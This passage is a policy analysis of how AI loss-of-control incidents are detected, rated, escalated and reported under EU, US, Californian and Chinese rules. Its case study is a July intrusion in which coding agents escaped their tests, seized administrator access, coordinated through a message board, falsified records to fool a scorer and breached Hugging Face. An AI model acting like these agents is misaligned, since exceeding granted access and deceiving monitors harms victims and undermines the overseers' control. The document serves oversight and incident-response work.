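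The choice of baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of 160, close to the real June figure, July's 306 incidents would add 126 and trigger the alarm at once. With a baseline of 220, the estimated average for January to May, July would add only 66. Someone who chose the baseline after seeing the July figure could decide whether the alarm went off, so the Observatory should fix it in advance and publish it. An alarm would then be a good reason to look at individual cases and ask providers for their session counts, but not enough to conclude that agents had become more dangerous.

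### What has changed since RAND's 2025 report

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the research organisation RAND, found that governments had no common framework for analysing the risk and that experts did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators. Openly available models were even harder to monitor, because anyone could modify and run them without oversight. RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, standard benchmarks and better exchange of information, including on who has large amounts of computing power.

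The Institute for Security and Technology has supplied early versions of some of this: a definition, a list of indicators and a scale, though nobody has to use them. A bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 has a broader definition, which covers any AI system that behaves contrary to instructions. Much milder incidents could therefore meet the bill's definition but not the institute's.

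The Observatory is closer to a working detection system, because it collects evidence continuously and does not need companies' permission. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote that nobody was monitoring real-world scheming across all AI models, but their own project covers only one social network. It would not have given early warning of the July agents, because only OpenAI's staff were in a position to post about them. Independent evaluators have gained more access to some companies, but that access depends on the companies' agreement.

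Progress on openly available models has been slowest. The Toronto worm showed what such models could do, and Matias and Zhang argue that the worm makes independent incident reporting urgent.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 3 December 2026) argued that companies had moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control still lagged behind the models' capabilities. Neither the Observatory nor the Institute for Security and Technology can make a company hand over data or stop a model, so their warnings work only if a company or a government decides to act on them.

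## Deciding when an incident is a crisis, and sharing the evidence

Escalation means handing an incident to someone with more authority. An engineer may take it to an executive, a company to a government, or one government to several others. Escalation criteria written in advance would have given OpenAI's on-call staff less discretion to let the run continue on 27 June.

Criteria for calling an incident a crisis usually weigh five things. Severity is how much harm people suffer, and spread is how many systems, companies or countries the harm reaches. Persistence is how hard the incident is to interrupt. Reversibility is how much of the damage anyone can undo. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, for example, but it can't take back a copied code repository. Uncertainty covers what nobody knows yet, including whether an AI was involved at all. An incident can rate high on one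 criterion and low on another. WannaCry rated high on spread because it reached systems worldwide, but low on persistence because one researcher stopped it the same day.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied a set of criteria to ten real incidents to see which would call for an international response. They started with 27 candidate criteria from AI law, public health, finance and other fields, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

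1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does existing law exclude the case, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor rates them together.
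5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

*Escalate* means governments need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means no international response is necessary. An incident is escalated if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes harm of at least Level 4 and spreads across borders.

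| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Many small harms rated together |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Many small harms rated together |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread, irreversible effects |
| Pravda network's poisoning of training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread, irreversible effects |
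| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent's attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign, limited harm |
| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Outside the scope |
| Missed warning before a school shooting | Discard | AI did not contribute to the attack |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious AI contribution, and were harder to apply to the deepfake and chatbot cases. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and OpenAI reported that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single image or conversation would be escalated, so the result depended on rating them together. Even then, neither case reached Level 4 in any category of harm.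 Both reached Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine ratings across categories. Someone applying the rules literally would not have escalated either case, although the study lists both as escalated.

The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the questions. An AI's help with a biological weapon is supposed to trigger escalation at once, but an assessor who cannot confirm the AI's role may never reach that trigger. AI involvement is often uncertain at the start of an incident, when a response would help most. Suspected AI help with such a weapon should probably pass the first question even when confidence is low.

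The espionage campaign may be overrated, since Anthropic kept control of Claude and shut the operation down, so none of the three immediate triggers obviously applies. The school shooting looks underrated, at least as a failure of early warning, because OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with the future attacker. Criteria based only on whether AI caused the harm leave out cases in which a company had evidence of a danger and did not share it.

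These judgements are open to dispute because there was no independent list of which incidents ought to escalate. Gomez and colleagues both wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. They tested ten notable cases and no routine ones, so the test could reveal missed incidents but not how many false alarms the criteria would cause in ordinary use.

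Continuous harm poses a separate difficulty. If chatbots harm a small share of users in every country every week, the cross-border criterion is always met, and escalation becomes permanent and therefore meaningless. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed it. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

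### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, offer a scale specifically for loss of control. They worry that vague definitions will lead people to cry wolf over minor events, and so make the public sceptical of serious ones. Their scale has three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
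- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion for attacks on data, or $100 million for attacks on physical infrastructure. An AI incident that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore be a national-level event and still count as a Deviation.

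Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that described a loss of control, and could estimate a cost for 12. They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, an incident that cost $10 million, 140 times less, would still score 47.

Their graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, but they used the same cost estimate for both, so the persistence axis adds no information. An attack that did $50 billion of damage in an hour would get the same persistence score as one that nobody could stop and that did $50 billion of damage over a year. All 12 scenarios also cost at least $30 billion, so none of them helps distinguish one Deviation from another.

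### Rating the July intrusion

On Apollo's scale, the July intrusion was a Deviation. The damage is very unlikely to have reached $1.4 billion, and OpenAI was able to stop the agents. WannaCry, which caused about $8 billion in damage, would have passed that threshold if an AI had caused it. The rating is reasonable, but it would have been the same on 27 June, before the breach, as on 20 July, so OpenAI's staff could not have used it to decide when to act.

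The result under the eight criteria depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If it means the developer cannot stop the system, the agents did not meet that criterion. If it means agents are acting outside their limits without the developer's knowledge, they met it by 8 July, when they got back onto the internet. Under that definition, the incident would have been escalated immediately, three days before the breach.

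Even on the narrower reading, the case would have warranted an alert, because it exposed a weakness that other developers shared. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. An assessor could rate these incidents together, but their combined known harm would probably still fall short of Level 4.

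Definitions in policy documents differ just as much. Stix and colleagues compare the EU's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with the International AI Safety Report, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". The July agents fit the first description but not the second.

### What companies must report, and how fast

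Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

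- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The July intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due by 25 July. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption might cover the research model that drove most of the intrusion, but it would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

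California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that even the theft of a model's weights counts only after it has led to harm, although the developer may see the theft and never learn what the thief did with the weights. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

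A model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only trigger that requires no confirmed harm. The behaviour must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it does not count if an evaluation was designed to elicit it. Some of the July agents falsified their records to fool an automated scorer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply, but it is much less clear whether the risk was high enough. If the intrusion qualified, OpenAI's report was due by 4 August.

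New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. If it had been in force and the intrusion had met its definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it.

A separate US federal rule, under a law known as CIRCIA, would require victims to report incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the law in 2022, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. A platform for sharing AI models might not count as critical infrastructure,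 in which case the rule would not cover it.

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, before any of the AI laws' reporting deadlines would have passed. A shorter deadline would therefore have made little difference, but counting the deadline from an earlier event could have. The table shows when a report would have been due if the deadline had been counted from the first security alert, the second, or attribution.

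| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, second alert | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, attribution | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadline had run from 27 June, a five-day rule would have given a regulator more than a week's notice of the first breach on 11 July, while under a 15-day rule the report might have arrived a day too late. But no law clearly required a report in June, when the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that make companies report near misses, although there are precedents in aviation, industrial safety and finance. A report would have helped only if an official had read it, understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

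### The October 2026 US practices

Three US agencies have since proposed a definition that would cover the June events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI.)

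The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. It does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Under the first definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 June, when agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. This was about two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

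The word "uninstructed" could be hard to apply early in an inquiry. If an agent misbehaves because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the agencies consider its actions instructed, so they don't count as the main cause of a control incident. But responders may need weeks to find out whether anyone planted an instruction. Until a company knows that someone did, it should treat the event as a control incident.

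| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organisational readiness |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

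Much of the advice on preparation applies to what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies recommend single-use machines, which would leave agents fewer places to store notes for one another. They also recommend that companies limit communication between agents to intended channels, allow network access only to approved addresses, and build ways to stop agents quickly. Companies should assume, they say, that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security. The recovery stage addresses OpenAI's decision on 7 July to resume its tests after repairing one server.

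Johnson highlights a recommendation that executives hear the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart work. This could have helped on 5 July, when the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, but only if someone had told them about it. The agencies also warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies had come to do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read.

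The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and scores, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common severity scale, two companies could both follow the guidance and rate the same event differently.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because the agencies wrote mainly for developers and voluntary guidance gives a victim no right to see a developer's logs. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But Hugging Face could not have used such a channel at OpenAI before 20 July, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. It needed to send its evidence to a place that every developer would check.

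NIST appears to recognise the gap. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. It lists information sharing, and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users, as work still to do.

### Regulators' demands for evidence

Regulators can demand evidence that companies do not volunteer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

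By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so these cases may settle how far the exemption goes.

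These powers could fill gaps in the public record, such as what OpenAI's staff knew in May. But they arrive late, and a subpoena cannot recover a log that a company has deleted. Evidence that a company gives to one regulator also does not automatically reach the victims or other governments.

### Acting before attribution

Governments may have to respond to an attack while its source is still unknown. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks. They did not know whether a foreign state, another group or an AI system acting by itself was responsible, and the answer affected which responses made sense. Sanctions might deter a state, but they would have no effect on a runaway AI, and the US could have reason to cooperate with a rival government against it.

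An exercise shows what people find difficult, but not which response would work. Still, real incidents support separating the actions that depend on identifying the culprit from those that don't. For example, Hugging Face contained the intrusion while it was still wrong about which kind of model had attacked it.

### China's rules and proposals for sharing across borders

China already includes AI in its national emergency planning, and its reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's. Under national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident above a set level of seriousness within one hour, and most other network operators have four hours. In an hour, a company can report little more than what has failed and where, which may be enough to start containing an attack but not to attribute it. The duty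 falls on whoever runs the affected network, so in a case like July's, an official would hear from the victim long before anyone identified the developer.

None of these national systems guarantees that a warning will reach other countries. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, call for shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements that let providers combine what they see. They also want arrangements with intelligence agencies to cover influence campaigns that developers cannot see.

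Governments could adapt reporting rules from other fields to AI. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. The AI equivalent might be an agent that escapes its test environment and reaches a stranger's system. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. AI companies now face subpoenas and possible fines over the incidents they would be asked to report, which gives their lawyers a reason to disclose as little as possible. Governments could reduce this conflict by agreeing not to use prompt reports to penalize companies, while keeping the power to punish concealment.

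The first exchange of evidence could be small. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only a few matching details, not full transcripts, to connect their inquiries. An international clearing house could collect hostnames, account names and hashes of stolen credentials, and tell two parties when their records match. Companies would reveal far less than by sharing prompts or model reasoning, and investigators could request the remaining evidence through formal channels.

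### Early escalation and false alarms

People who escalate early will sometimes be wrong. The decision is worth it on average if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that early action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. If pausing a test for a day costs $100,000 and would prevent $10 million in damage from a real danger, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 1%. With figures like these, OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June even if its staff had thought an outside breach very unlikely.

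The calculation is different for an international response, which takes far more resources and loses credibility with each false alarm. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A thousand in three months would be about 11 a day, and officials would soon start ignoring emergency calls if they received one for each escape.

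The threshold should therefore rise with the disruption and damage a response could cause. Suspicion alone can justify pausing a run, because staff can restart it the next day. A confirmed escape could require a short, confidential report to a regulator, who can look for a pattern across companies. Governments can reserve an emergency response for severe harm, harm spreading faster than one country can contain it, or a system that its developer cannot stop. Publicly blaming a company or a state needs the strongest evidence, because a retraction may not undo the damage.
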